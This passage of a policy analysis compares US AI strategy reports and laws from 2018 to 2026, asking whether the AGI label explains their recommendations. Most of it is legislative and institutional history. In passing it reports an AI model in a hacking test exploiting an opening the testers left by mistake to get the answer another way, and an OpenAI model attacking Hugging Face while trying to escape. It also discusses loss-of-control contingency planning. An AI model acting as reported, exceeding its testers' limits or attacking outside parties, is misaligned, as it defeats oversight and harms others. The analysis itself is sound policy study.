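The growing abilities of AI models justify such tests without any reference to AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues agree. They find the term "not very useful" because an AI system could threaten security long before it can fold clothes, and they would base policy on particular skills such as hacking and virology. CNAS (2025) likewise argued from current capabilities that the information AI companies share voluntarily will probably not be enough. The government now evaluates some models, but the examples in Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* are all Chinese, and it is unclear how agencies use the results.

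The reports agreed on testing but not on licensing. Hendrycks and colleagues opposed licensing because good safety practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They preferred to presume that developers are partly responsible if someone uses their AI to cause great harm, which would give companies a reason to improve safeguards without waiting for a rule. Gladstone's 2024 plan had called for both licensing and liability.

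The recommendation to plan for losing control of an AI system has an earlier source in defense writing, *Technology Roulette* (2018), which Hendrycks and colleagues cite. In it, the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig warned that armed forces would sometimes lose control of the complex technologies they created, and he wanted countries, including adversaries, to prepare common contingency plans. The table codes the recommendation as new only because the comparison is limited to the AI Commission, RAND's 2019 review and the other official reports.

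Danzig was thinking of accidents, sabotage and unexpected interactions, however, and his argument did not depend on a machine that outwits its operators. Gladstone's 2024 plan added that possibility, along with a list of warning signs and emergency powers to act on them. RAND's Jim Mitre asked for similar plans a year later. As evidence, Harris and Harris described a hacking test in which the target system failed to start. OpenAI's o1-preview model searched the network, found an opening that the testers had left by mistake, and used it to get the answer another way. The model was far from AGI, yet the testers had not foreseen what it would do. Officials could use a plan for that kind of surprise today, but a plan for an AI system that hides its intentions and copies itself to other countries may have to work the first time anyone needs it.

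## Recent reports that avoid the AGI label or do not depend on it

The advice with no precedent in earlier defense reports, such as licensing and sabotage, came mostly from people who expected AGI or superintelligence soon. Other advisers, writing in the same months about the same AI models, avoided the term "AGI" or looked for measures that would make sense whether or not it arrived soon. Where they gave the same new advice, the technology is a better explanation for it than the AGI label.

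### The Center for a New American Security in 2019 and 2025

On December 17, 2019, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *The American AI Century*, an AI strategy with a foreword by Robert Work, the AI Commission's vice chair. The strategy's seven groups of recommendations cover research, talent, technology theft, hardware, norms, government readiness, and standards, and none of them concerns AGI.

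CNAS's largest request was to raise federal spending on AI research to $25 billion a year by fiscal year 2025, about five times the 2020 level. To show that the country could afford this, it cited the Manhattan Project, which cost $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and the much more expensive Apollo program. CNAS was therefore already using the comparison with crash programs in 2019, to support an ordinary research budget.

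Much of the rest resembles what the AI Commission recommended in 2021. CNAS wanted more visas for skilled workers, including a new visa for AI students who promised to work in the United States for ten years. It wanted the United States and its allies to agree on broad restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China, but thought controls on chips themselves should be "rare and targeted".

Two smaller proposals are more relevant to the comparison with 2025. A new White House subcommittee on AI standards would advise on which tests companies could reliably run themselves and which the government should run, with medical devices and self-driving cars among the examples. A permanent "horizon scanning" group of officials and outside experts would watch AI research worldwide so that a breakthrough or hidden project would not take the country by surprise.

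In November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, started from a problem that hardly existed in 2019: a few companies understood the most capable AI far better than the government did. As evidence of fast progress, they noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 could complete programming tasks that take a person about five minutes, and that two and a half years later GPT-5 could complete tasks that take over two hours. They worried about autonomous cyber weapons, amateurs learning to make biological weapons, and AI systems that malfunction or escape control. Their nine recommendations do not mention AGI, and the summary and introduction make the case for them without it.

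The table splits one of the nine in two and pairs each with the closest item from 2019. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

| Egan and colleagues, 2025 | CNAS, 2019 | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Make CAISI the lead agency on AI risks and fund it properly | Subcommittee on AI standards and measurement | Enlarged |
| Protect whistleblowers at AI companies | None | New |
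| Prepare to require testing and information from developers | Advice on which tests the government should run | Redirected |
| Working group on AI and national security | Regular horizon-scanning meetings | Redirected |
| Contingency plans for AI emergencies | None | New |
| Regular reports to Congress | Horizon-scanning reports for policymakers | Carried over |
| Common policies with allies | Common norms with allies | Carried over |
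| Joint exercises and response plans with AI companies | None | New |
| Reviews after AI incidents | None | New |
| Talks on incident response, including with adversaries | Norms agreed with allies and partners | Redirected |

The four new items all concern emergencies or the people who might warn of them. Gladstone's 2024 plan and RAND's Jim Mitre had also asked for contingency plans, and both had written about AGI. Egan and colleagues gave much the same advice but based it on the abilities of existing models and the slowness of government. They argued that policymakers who wait for complete evidence could act too late, because safeguards take time to develop.

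The two CNAS reports have different authors, and CNAS takes no institutional positions. Egan and colleagues also covered only risk management, so the absence of visas and research budgets from their list doesn't mean that anyone at CNAS had stopped supporting those measures.

### The White House plan of July 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan came out on July 23, 2025. The White House's page for it, *America's AI Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and divides the plan into innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan does not use the term AGI, as The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) pointed out a week later.

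Many of the tasks in the full text, the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), are nevertheless familiar from the AGI-centered reports:

- CAISI would lead tests of the most capable American models, in partnership with their developers, for help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It would also check foreign models for back doors.
- The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies would help AI companies guard against hackers and disloyal employees.
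- Several agencies would write standards for data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments.
- The Commerce Department would explore using chips' location-checking features to catch smuggling. It would also extend export controls from complete chipmaking machines to their subsystems.
- The Pentagon would train its staff, set up a virtual proving ground for AI, choose which of its workflows to automate first, and arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency.

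The next table matches these and a few other actions with both generations of reports.

| Action Plan, 2025 | AGI-centered advice | Earlier reports, 2018–2021 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of frontier models | Hendrycks and colleagues: mandatory tests | AI Commission: tests of the government's own AI | Redirected |
| Security help for AI companies | SCSP: cybersecurity standards | AI Commission: protection of research | Redirected |
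| High-security government data centers | Harris and Harris: SL5 security | AI Commission: security of government AI | Enlarged |
| Location checks on chips | None before the plan in the reports compared | AI Commission: quarterly sales reports | Enlarged |
| Controls on chipmaking subsystems | SCSP: controls on hardware designs | AI Commission: controls on parts for EUV machines | Enlarged |
| Intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Gladstone: AI Observatory | CNAS: horizon scanning | Redirected |
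| Research on understanding and controlling AI | Gladstone: safety research | RAND: joint work on testing methods | Redirected |
| AI in incident response plans | Gladstone and Mitre: contingency plans | None | New |
| Adoption across the Pentagon | Mitre: let operators experiment | RAND and the AI Commission | Carried over |
| Priority computing in an emergency | U.S.-China Commission: DX rating | None | New |

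In its AI Action Plan, the White House justified testing American models by arguing that the United States was ahead, so the dangers in its models were probably ones that adversaries' models would soon have too. That argument does not depend on AGI. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI put the testing section first among the plan's promising parts, although he thought the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. Hendrycks and colleagues had wanted the tests to be mandatory. The White House preferred partnership with companies, and Egan and colleagues later suggested preparing a mandatory system in case partnership failed. These disagreements are about how far to trust companies and have little to do with the AGI label.

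The match on data centers is more surprising, because SL5, the highest security level in RAND's study, had seemed hard to justify without AGI. The White House had a simpler reason to want security close to SL5, since AI would probably process some of the government's most sensitive data. That reason applies only to the government's own data centers, while Harris and Harris wanted to secure those of the companies working on superintelligence.

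The plan has a section on adoption by the armed forces, the main subject of the 2019 and 2021 reports. The AGI-centered reports mostly left adoption out. Breaking Defense observed that Responsible AI, part of the Pentagon's older work on ethics, had survived even though Trump had revoked many of President Biden's AI directives, and that the plan called for officials to keep refining the program.

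The White House did not adopt a crash program to acquire AGI, licenses for developers, or threats to sabotage rival projects. It did not require licenses because the administration was promising to remove regulations, and a government would be unlikely to announce sabotage in a public plan. The absence of a crash program is more informative, because the White House described AI as a race it had to win, and both SCSP and the U.S.-China Commission had already proposed such a program. The White House chose instead to let companies build AI and to help them with land, permits and electricity.

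The comparison is weakened because people who write labeled and unlabeled reports read each other's work and share advisers. Egan and colleagues, for example, thank Bullock for comments on their drafts. Someone who feared AGI may have first proposed an idea that others later adopted without using the term. The match in recommendations therefore shows that officials can justify most of this advice without AGI, but not that anyone would have thought of it as early if nobody had worried about AGI.

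### Advice meant to hold with or without AGI

Other authors discussed AGI openly but tried not to bet on it. At the Capitol forum in September 2025, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) co-hosted and funded, about 80 officials, researchers and company representatives looked for "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps that would be worthwhile however AI develops. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) drew up six options from the discussion:

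- define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research or working alone for long periods
- give the government its own capacity to test AI
- rehearse AI emergencies and plan for them
- exchange information regularly with AI companies
- create a center to coordinate the government's work on AI risk, modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
- work more closely with allies.

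Five of the FAS recommendations have a close counterpart in the CNAS list by Egan and colleagues, which came out two months earlier. The exception is the new definition, which is needed only if people are already arguing about AGI. Both groups were writing for the same government, but FAS used AGI in its title and CNAS left it out of its recommendations. Their advice differs mainly in scale, since FAS suggested a new center and Egan and colleagues wanted a working group.

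The forum's participants were skeptical of a Manhattan Project for AI. The original depended on secrecy and government control, while AI research is largely private and international. FLI had asked the White House in March 2025 for a moratorium on AI that might escape human control, but the six options do not include one. This is unsurprising, because a moratorium is too controversial for a group looking for steps everyone can accept.

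In a background paper for the forum, Oliver Stephenson of FAS explained that such a list can't cover everything because some measures may be essential if AGI is imminent but useless or harmful if AI spreads gradually, as electricity did. Large government projects could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which could be wasted if the forecast is wrong.

A March 2025 workshop in Ottawa shows how much the forecast matters. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, brought together about 30 security officials, researchers and company representatives to consider five futures for 2030. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) presents the results, with a possible response to each future.

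| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls near its current level | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defenses |
| Advanced AI, but not AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Several superintelligences under human control | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | International cooperation to avoid conflict |
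| One superintelligence under human control | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that it serves humanity |
| Superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction | International cooperation to stop anyone from building it |

The advice for a stall could have come from the 2019 reports, while the advice for uncontrolled superintelligence amounts to a worldwide ban. Because the authors, date and government were the same and only the assumption about AI changed, this comparison is cleaner than any between two institutions. However, Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the scenarios to bring out neglected dangers, so some variation in the advice was inevitable.

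Their own recommendations go well beyond no-regrets measures. They want governments to prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years, and they pass on participants' proposals to prevent anyone from developing AGI until the risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process. Citing Hendrycks and colleagues, they also suggest that governments consider agreed procedures for sabotage and retaliation. Preventing AGI would have little downside if AGI were impossible, and the most if it were possible and safe, because everyone would lose its benefits in the meantime.

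The longest of these lists came out in August 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded with 23 "low-regret" recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They thought the companies were making real progress toward automating AI research, but were much less sure how far it would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be.

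So they looked for measures that would target only serious and irreversible harms and hardly slow the use of existing AI. They also wanted the measures to have few downsides or bring other benefits if the danger never came, to avoid punishing cautious companies and countries, and to be hard for a future regulator to abuse.

"Low-regret" is a weaker standard than "no-regrets". Suppose a measure costs $10 million, would prevent $500 million of damage if automated research got out of control, and is useless otherwise. It's worth buying if the chance of that happening is above 2%, so someone who puts the chance at zero should not buy it. A no-regrets measure would be worth the money even to that person.

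Many of the proposals in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, would also make sense to someone who doubts AGI is near. The report recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, protection for whistleblowers, better defenses against cyberattacks and epidemics, faster permits for power lines, and China-wide export controls on the immersion lithography tools used to print advanced chips. CNAS recommended equipment controls in 2019, as did the AI Commission in 2021, but the reason for them is now partly new. Fist and colleagues estimated that the United States was about eight months ahead of China and could extend its lead to more than two years, which would give it time to deal with the risks and a stronger position in negotiations.

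They also wanted the government to build a small data center at SL4 or SL5. RAND estimated that a first version would cost $37 million to $50 million. The data center could protect a company's most sensitive model from theft in an emergency. Its security would also protect outsiders during tests of models that might try to escape, as an OpenAI model had recently done when it attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

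Nine of the 23 recommendations mainly prepare for limits on automated research. Six of those concern verification, which means ways for countries that do not trust each other to check how AI chips are used. For example, governments might one day agree to run existing models but not to let AI design its successors. Fist and colleagues described several ways to check compliance with such an agreement, including power meters that reveal what kind of work a data center is doing, and a trusted AI system that inspects secret records, reports only whether anyone has broken the agreement, and then erases its memory.

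Spot checks are the easiest method to follow. Inspectors rerun a small random sample of a data center's jobs to see whether the results match what the operator declared. If 1% of the jobs break the agreement and rerunning such a job always exposes it, the chance that a random sample of 300 jobs includes none of them is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors would catch the operator about 95% of the time. The method fails if the operator has another data center that nobody knows about, which is why Fist and colleagues also wanted intelligence agencies to look for hidden chips.

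None of this verification technology is mature, and by their count barely 50 people in the world were working on it. They proposed a consortium of government and companies, prizes, research programs and a demonstration data center. Their precedent was Project Vela, the American program to detect Soviet nuclear tests after the two countries agreed to limit testing. The 2018–2021 reports compared here contain no similar program for AI, so these recommendations count as new.

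The 23 recommendations from Fist and colleagues make little sense without a fear of runaway progress. They built their case on "automated AI R&D" instead of AGI, but they wanted plans for the day after "explosive growth in capabilities", which is close to what many people fear from AGI. Sorting reports by a search for "AGI" would therefore put these recommendations in the wrong group.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) welcomed the list in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, writing that the recommendations would give countries more "moves they can make on the gameboard". This is a fair description of the verification work, which creates options without committing anyone to use them. It is also a comfortable position for Anthropic, which is automating its own research, because most of the list would not restrict that research yet.

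### Whether the term helps policy

Some critics think officials would do better without the term AGI. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI*, which CNAS also posted on its website, praised the White House for leaving it out. The article argued that AGI has no clear definition and that interest in it distracts from the harder question of how to deploy AI well. AI companies gain users, data and revenue from the excitement about AGI.

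The definition of AGI is a problem for policy. Speakers at the FAS forum described AGI as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, as a "deception machine" that leaves governments unable to tell what is true, and as a system that speeds up AI research. A model might meet one of these descriptions years before the others, so a ban or government contract that depended on AGI would take effect at a different time under each. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had to add "appropriately defined" to the proposal to prevent AGI.

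In the Perry World House essay *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Jon Lindsay (2025) compared talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world. Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He argued that computers do not care about anything and so cannot supply the judgment that war requires. He expected people to keep setting goals and making moral choices while machines got better at sensing, predicting and shooting.

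Lindsay's main example was a book by Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt, the AI Commission's former chair, in which AI brings both order and chaos, both certainty and ignorance. Lindsay thought stories about AGI could support any policy because, in logic, anything follows from a contradiction. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because one passage he quotes predicts that humanity will either lose control of a race or submit to its winner. Predicting that one of two incompatible things will happen is not a contradiction, but it does make a theory hard to test, which may be the better complaint.

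His argument about interests is stronger. AI companies can use talk of AGI to attract investment and to ask for safety rules that new competitors cannot afford, and defense contractors can sell weapons by warning that China will get there first. Meanwhile, he wrote, armed forces neglect ordinary problems such as overconfidence in automation, organizations too complicated to run, and officers who depend on AI and lose the habit of thinking for themselves. SCSP's AGI memo fits this pattern, since it left out talent and AI testing. But the neglect isn't inevitable, because Fist and colleagues took the prospect of runaway AI seriously and most of the items on their list were still practical.

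Lindsay's forecast is hard to rely on. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues wrote that AI regularly made impressive breakthroughs in mathematics and was superhuman at many parts of programming and cybersecurity. This is consistent with Lindsay's view, since he had allowed for machines that beat people at particular tasks. But it means that a government could face most of the dangers on RAND's list of five AGI problems even if Lindsay is right about judgment.

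Supporters of the term reply that governments plan for the AI they already have. Several speakers at the FAS forum described US government efforts as fragmented and aimed at current applications. Cass-Beggs and da Mota called it imprudent to be unprepared for AGI within five years, given the pace of progress, the level of investment and the views of credible scientists. Supporters argue that naming AGI makes officials consider events they would otherwise dismiss, especially the loss of control over an AI system and a sudden shift in power between countries.

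The White House plan partly supports this reply. It includes research on controlling AI, but its section on incidents covers failures that disrupt critical services and recommends adding AI to existing cybersecurity playbooks. Nothing in the plan prepares for a system that resists being turned off. Yet two groups raised loss of control without relying on the term AGI. Egan and colleagues named it among their reasons for contingency planning, and Fist and colleagues listed it as one of three main risks, along with new weapons and the concentration of power in a single company.

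In 2019, CNAS was already worried about sudden shifts in power caused by technological surprise. Its horizon scanning would have warned officials of a foreign breakthrough but given them no plan for responding. SCSP and Mitre added such plans after they had started writing about AGI, though an adviser could have noticed the gap without knowing the term.

FAS proposes defining advanced AI by particular abilities, which would keep most of what supporters of the term "AGI" want from it. Officials could decide in advance how to respond if an AI system automated most AI research or ran for weeks without supervision, and they could test for both abilities. They could then act without first agreeing on whether the system was AGI.

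## What Congress and the Pentagon adopted from each generation

Checking which recommendations the government adopted can help show whether the AGI-centered reports repeated earlier advice because nobody had carried it out or just gave it a new label. In the first case, the government should not have adopted most of the advice in those reports by January 2025, when SCSP wrote its memo.

Below, a recommendation is "adopted" if the government did the main thing the advisers asked for, and "partly adopted" if it did so on a much smaller scale, or formally but not in practice.

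### The Pentagon's first AI strategy

The Pentagon wrote its first AI strategy in 2018, before the AI Commission had met, and published an unclassified summary in February 2019. The strategy defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. It had five parts: using AI in important missions, building shared data and tools so units could develop their own applications, training a workforce, working with companies and allies, and leading in military ethics and AI safety. The newly created JAIC would do much of the work.

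The NDAA for fiscal year 2019 created the AI Commission and, in section 238, required the secretary of defense to put a senior official in charge of coordinating AI. The section's five-part legal definition of AI was broad enough to include AGI from the start, since one part covers systems "designed to think or act like a human".

Some of the later advice covered commitments the Pentagon had already made but not yet met. In 2018 it promised to train its people and make AI safe, and RAND in 2019 and the AI Commission in 2021 urged it to do both.

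### How the Commission's proposals became law

The Commission wrote its recommendations as draft laws and delivered them in time for the annual defense bill. In the summer of 2020, Representative Elise Stefanik offered a package of them as an amendment. A log from the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) lists the package in the same bundle as a proposal about clouds and reflected sunlight. Members vote once on the whole bundle, which helps inexpensive, uncontroversial proposals pass.

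The resulting law, the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, had the JAIC report directly to the deputy secretary of defense and let it award up to $75 million a year in contracts. RAND had suggested going further by giving the JAIC authority over the armed services' AI budgets, but Congress did not. The law also set up a task force to plan a national computing resource for AI researchers, and it authorized subsidies for chip factories but did not fund them.

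The next year's NDAA added smaller items from the Commission's list, such as requirements that the Pentagon set metrics for its progress in using AI and teach senior leaders about emerging technology.

Chip manufacturing was the Commission's biggest success. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for factories, while the Commission's leaders had asked for perhaps $35 billion. The Act also gave manufacturers a 25% tax credit, less than the 40% the Commission had wanted, and Congress raised it to 35% in 2025.

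In the same act, Congress adopted weaker forms of two other proposals. The Commission had wanted a separate National Technology Foundation, but Congress instead gave the existing National Science Foundation a technology directorate. The Commission had also wanted a council to write and enforce a national science and technology strategy. Congress told the White House science office to write one but did not create the council.

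The computing resource only reached the pilot stage. In January 2023, the task force estimated that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. A year later, the National Science Foundation began a pilot that relied heavily on computing time, data and models contributed by companies and other agencies. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to make the resource permanent, did not pass before the Congress considering it ended.

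### An office that rose and fell

In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC with its chief data officer and its Defense Digital Service, according to Defense Daily. The new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) also reported to the deputy secretary. This partly provided the central leadership that RAND and the Commission had recommended.

The Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO) reported directly to the deputy secretary for three years. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the office under the authority of the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). He wrote in a memo that the move carried out the AI Action Plan's instruction to drive AI adoption, and the CDAO (2025) announced that the change would speed up the department's transformation.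 The direct line to the deputy secretary had been one of the Commission's first successes, and the Pentagon ended it to pursue the Commission's own goal of AI adoption.

### What the government never built

The Commission's workforce recommendations fared worst, although it had called people the most essential requirement. The Digital Service Academy, its proposed university, never opened. In late 2022 Congress gave a similar name to a Pentagon scholarship program, whose students attend existing colleges and then work for the department. Bills to create a civilian digital reserve failed. The Trump administration later started a US Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 technologists into government for two-year terms. This helps with the shortage of technologists but is much less ambitious than a new university.

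Congress did not pass the Commission's immigration reforms either. In September 2025 the President moved the other way and imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers.

Research funding also fell far short of the Commission's targets for 2025. Civilian AI spending reached about a fifth of its target. The Pentagon requested roughly $1.8 billion for AI that year, compared with the $8 billion the Commission wanted, though these two Pentagon figures may not cover exactly the same programs.

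One diplomatic proposal did better than these. The Commission had wanted China and Russia to commit to keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep that control, but Russia did not join.

Congress and the Pentagon were quicker to reorganize offices than to pay for research or change immigration law. The exception was chip subsidies, which were expensive but had support that the other proposals lacked, because a chip shortage had shut down car factories in 2021 and the money would build plants in particular states.

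### The committee that Congress created for AGI

The later reports' clearest effect on the law is a requirement that the Pentagon set up a steering committee on AGI and other advanced AI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that House and Senate negotiators included the requirement in the compromise NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which they published in December 2025. The President signed it on December 18. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, provides the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

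The committee has 13 officials named by position, including the second-ranking officers of the military services, four under secretaries and the chief digital and AI officer. The secretary can add representatives of other parts of the department. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. They have six duties:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI
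- forecast the models, chips, infrastructure and other technologies that could lead to AGI
- assess what adversaries may do with AI, including any attempt to build AGI
- analyze how advanced AI would affect the Pentagon's networks and the commanders who use them
- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with ethical limits, ways for humans to override it, and estimates of the money and people required
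- analyze the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop options to defend against it.

Congress had authorized something similar five years earlier, when Section 236 of the fiscal 2021 NDAA let the secretary create a steering committee on emerging technology and national security threats. An online summary of the section, *DOD*, describes the committee's job as developing a strategy for the organizational changes, new capabilities and investments needed to keep the armed forces' technological superiority. The AI Commission had proposed the committee and wanted the deputy secretary, the vice chairman and a senior intelligence official to lead it together. Congress first left out the intelligence agencies, then amended the section a year later to add the Director of National Intelligence, as AGORA's *Improvements Relating to Steering Committee on Emerging Technology and National Security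 Threats* shows.

| | Section 236, fiscal 2021 | Section 1535, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Optional | Required by April 1, 2026 |
| Subject | Emerging technology, including AI | Advanced AI, including AGI |
| Members named first | Deputy secretary and vice chairman | The same two, as co-chairs |
| Work on strategy | Organization, capabilities and investment | Adoption, oversight and resources |
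| Work on threats | Emerging threats and steps to address them | Adversaries' AI and defenses against it |
| Main audience | Secretary of defense | Congress and the public |
| End date | October 1, 2024 | December 31, 2027 |

Under both laws, the same senior officials study a technology, judge the threat and write a strategy. The AGI committee counts as redirected because it applies this existing approach to a narrower subject. Its most important improvement, which has little to do with AGI, is that section 1535 sets a deadline, whereas the secretary could legally ignore section 236.

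The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) matters less to section 1535 than news coverage suggested. It appears in four of the six duties, but in three of them it follows the word "including", so those duties would stand without it. Only the forecasting duty depends on the term, because the committee has to look for technologies that could make AGI possible. The section's instruction to write policy for systems that do not exist yet is new. Section 236 had a strategy for future technology but did not address how commanders would oversee or override a machine more capable than any they had used.

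Congress also left AGI undefined in the final text, which defines "innovation ecosystem" and borrows the 2018 definition of "artificial intelligence". An earlier version of the bill had described AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to Lawfare. The omission matters less for a committee that writes reports than it would for a contract or a ban, because nothing in the section takes effect when someone achieves AGI.

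The mandate is milder than what the AGI reports recommended. SCSP wanted options to destroy, disrupt or delay an adversary's AGI, while Congress asked for options to defend against it. RAND's Jim Mitre wanted plans for losing control of an AI system. The committee must consider human overrides, but the section does not require an emergency plan in case an override fails. SCSP's proposed steering committee would have had money and access to the President, while this one has no staff or budget of its own.

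### What the committee has done

*The NDAA*, a July 2026 review for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), reported that no public material as of June 30 showed whether the Pentagon had created the committee by the April deadline or held a meeting. The law does not require the department to announce either, so the lack of public material is weak evidence that nothing happened.

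The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. Depending on when it started, it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who may produce a report that satisfies Congress but avoids hard disagreements. They note that similar committees have helped the Pentagon modernize its software and adopt autonomous systems, but others mainly served to show Congress that the department was paying attention.

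In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to arrange a briefing on the committee for Senate staff within 60 days, and suggested that the committee focus on competition with China. Such pressure may matter most after the report, when the committee will exist for another eleven months with no further product due.

### Older advice in the same law

Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, including the AGI committee. Several of the others are closer to what RAND and the AI Commission recommended before 2022, and the main duties they impose do not depend on AGI.

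Section 1533 requires a team led by the chief digital and AI officer to write a standard method for assessing the performance, security and ethical compliance of the Pentagon's AI models. RAND had recommended a joint effort on testing methods in 2019. The team has until June 2027 to finish the method and until January 2028 to apply it to major systems, so the first full set of results could arrive more than eight years after RAND's review. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so the assessment could miss an extremely capable model that is still in research or that only a few dozen specialists use.

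Section 1534 creates a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff, from beginners to experts, can try out AI without endangering real operations. In 2019, RAND recommended that operators experiment with AI, and Mitre repeated the advice in 2025.

Section 1513 is closer to the AGI reports. It requires a security framework for AI that covers disloyal insiders, poisoned training data and tampering, and it requires the Pentagon to apply the framework to contractors through its purchasing rules. SCSP had asked for mandatory cybersecurity standards for AGI developers. The law applies only to companies that do AI work for the Pentagon, though these include several leading developers. Officials must also weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

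### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

Hegseth had largely settled that trade-off within a month. His AI strategy of January 9, 2026 is six pages long and organized around seven "Pace-Setting Projects", according to Breaking Defense. Three are for combat. One brings elite units and technologists together to find new ways of fighting with AI, another develops AI agents for planning and managing battles, and the third improves simulations. Two concern intelligence and deterrence. Of the last two, one gives the department's roughly three million people access to commercial models, and the other uses AI agents for office work.

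This is a program for adoption, like the 2018 strategy, and its first project is close to the experimental units that RAND proposed in 2019. RAND had also wanted measurable goals and regular reviews. Hegseth gave the CDAO 30 days to define measures of how fast it was deploying AI and ordered it to report at least monthly, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. This resembles RAND's method, but RAND had wanted to measure more than speed.

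The largest change from the earlier advice is in safety. The 2018 strategy made ethics and safety one of its five parts. Hegseth's 2026 memo, as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its operators intend. The AI Commission had argued that commanders would not use systems they could not trust, so it saw testing as a condition for moving fast. Neither view depends on AGI, but Hegseth's becomes harder to defend as systems become more capable.

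Organizational problems also persisted. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the JAIC when RAND reviewed it, told Breaking Defense that Hegseth's accompanying reorganization blurred the lines between the department's technology offices, and he predicted friction. RAND had found similar confusion about who was in charge of AI seven years earlier.

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following the President's order on terminology. The office's programs, contracts and partnerships continued as before, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Under the order, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the name more aspirational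 than accurate. The new name is therefore not evidence that the Pentagon rebuilt its AI effort around superintelligence.

### The Genesis Mission

The government's closest equivalent to a Manhattan Project for AI is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories into one platform. Researchers would use it to train AI models for science and to build agents that propose and test hypotheses.

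The order gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The U.S.-China Commission had asked for a program to acquire AGI, and SCSP for moonshots with the same aim. The Genesis Mission repeats the Manhattan Project comparison and some of the urgency, but its goal is to speed up scientific research, not to obtain AGI. The order provided no new money and made the work subject to congressional appropriations. The mission more closely resembles the AI Commission's proposal for shared computing and data for researchers, with the national laboratories at the center, so it partly adopts the 2021 advice at least as much as the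 2024 proposal. Much of its hardware could still help someone build AGI.

### The defense bill for fiscal year 2027

The next NDAA will show whether AGI has gained a lasting place in defense law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version 44 to 12 on June 4, 2026, MeriTalk reported, and the full House had passed the bill by late July (Ioanes, 2026, *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*). The Senate committee approved its own version in June. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared those two texts in mid-October, so the provisions below may change or disappear in the final law.

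The House Armed Services subcommittee text includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying new models rapidly. The reporting program resembles the incident reviews that Egan and colleagues recommended at CNAS, a recommendation that didn't rely on AGI. The deployment framework fits Hegseth's strategy. So does a June 5 presidential memorandum that gave the Pentagon 120 days to make it easier to bring in the most advanced models from several companies.

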